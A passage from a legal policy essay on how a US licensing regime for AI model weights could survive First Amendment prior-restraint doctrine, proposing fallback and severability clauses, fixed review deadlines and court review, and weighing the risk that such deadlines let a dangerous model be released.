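Vagle proposes putting First Amendment protections in any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. If courts later hold that weights are not speech, the agency will have done some unnecessary work, but if Congress omits the protections and courts hold that weights are speech, they may strike down the whole system, perhaps while a dangerous model is awaiting release. Mark and Scher likewise advise policymakers to assume strong First Amendment protection. The advice especially suits open-weight models, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

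An agency that must prove its case will sometimes lose even when a model is dangerous. Congress could limit that risk with a fallback clause. The main procedure would follow Thomas and let the developer sue, but if a court held that full Freedman applied, the agency would have to sue instead. Congress wrote such a fallback into a 1985 budget law, and it took effect when the Supreme Court struck down the main procedure in Bowsher v. Synar (1986).

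The statute should also specify which of its provisions become void if a court strikes down others. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill doesn't make its override of state laws depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could survive, leaving neither the federal duties nor the overridden state laws in force.

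Besides procedural safeguards like Freedman's, Mark and Scher make several recommendations from outside First Amendment law:

- Congress should grant the power explicitly. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance.
- The statute should say when a developer gains a legal interest in its model or licence, because the government must generally offer a hearing before taking such an interest away.
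- The agency should keep evidence of why it refused one company and approved another, in case the first claims arbitrary treatment.
- Licences should lapse unless the developer renews them, so that no developer gains a permanent entitlement.

The last recommendation is risky, because yearly renewal helped give Lakewood's mayor power over his critics. If licences for AI models must expire, renewal should be automatic unless the agency shows new evidence of danger.

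The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary government power to restrict models, limited by disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the government uses. That breadth is the most valuable part of the proposal, because an administration could otherwise avoid a careful AI statute by sending another export letter. Disclosure would let a refused developer compare its treatment with its competitors', although trade secrets and dangerous details would need redaction.

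The override would probably do less. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision without passing a law and presenting it to the president, so a president who had restricted a model could veto a bill to release it.

A statute that combined the strongest parts of designs (b) and (d) with this advice might work as follows:

1. The developer submits a nearly final model, and the agency runs only the tests named in a published regulation. Examiners may not question the model about politics or any other unrelated subject.
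2. The developer submits the finished model. Within 14 days, the agency approves it or sues. It may stop the clock only if the developer has left out an item on a published list.
3. The court rules within 60 days, and the model stays unreleased until then.
4. The government must prove that the model crossed the published threshold, that release would add to a serious danger and that no lesser safeguard would work.
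5. If the government loses or misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. If the government wins, the developer may add safeguards and apply again at any time.

The procedure would probably satisfy Freedman if the court met its deadline. A refusal based on what the model can explain to people would still face strict scrutiny.

### Would the safeguards let a dangerous model out?

One objection is that Freedman's rules suit films better than weapons. A missed deadline at a film board lets some people see an obscene film, but at an AI agency it may let the developer publish weights that nobody can withdraw.

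American drug law once had a similar default. As Salvador recounts, Congress tightened the law in 1938 after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration then had only 60 days to refuse a new drug. In the early 1960s, its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, off the American market, partly by repeatedly finding the manufacturer's application incomplete. Each finding restarted the 60 days. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. Kelsey's delays prevented a disaster, but a court applying Freedman would object to an official who could restart a deadline whenever she liked.

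Freedman requires the agency to approve the model or go to court by the deadline, even if its research is unfinished. The model can stay unreleased for a short time while a judge decides. An agency with an alarming early result could sue on the fourteenth day and use the next 60 days to gather more evidence. It would need enough staff to do this for every model. Khan likewise argues that the duty to be tested under OpenAI's plan means little if CAISI cannot keep up. Congress could also include a clause that automatically sends a case to a judge if the agency misses its deadline. This would put a judge in control of any further delay, though no court has ruled on such a clause for AI.

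For real emergencies, Mark and Scher cite decisions that let officials act before a hearing, such as a 1908 case on the seizure of spoiled food. Those decisions did not concern speech, so they support a hold of a few days better than one of several months.

The objection is much stronger when the tests are inconclusive, because the developer then wins even if a longer study would have shown that the model was dangerous. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can monitor and switch off. For published weights, a statute could let the judge extend the hold once so the agency could finish a named experiment. The Supreme Court said in the customs case that time limits may vary with the context, and the government could argue that an irreversible release justifies a longer limit.

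If the results were still inconclusive after the extra time, the full Freedman rules would allow the model's release. The looser Thomas rules might prevent that for a hacking test, but probably not for a test of written instructions on growing a pathogen. The government would need a reliable test for pathogen instructions before its first case came to court.
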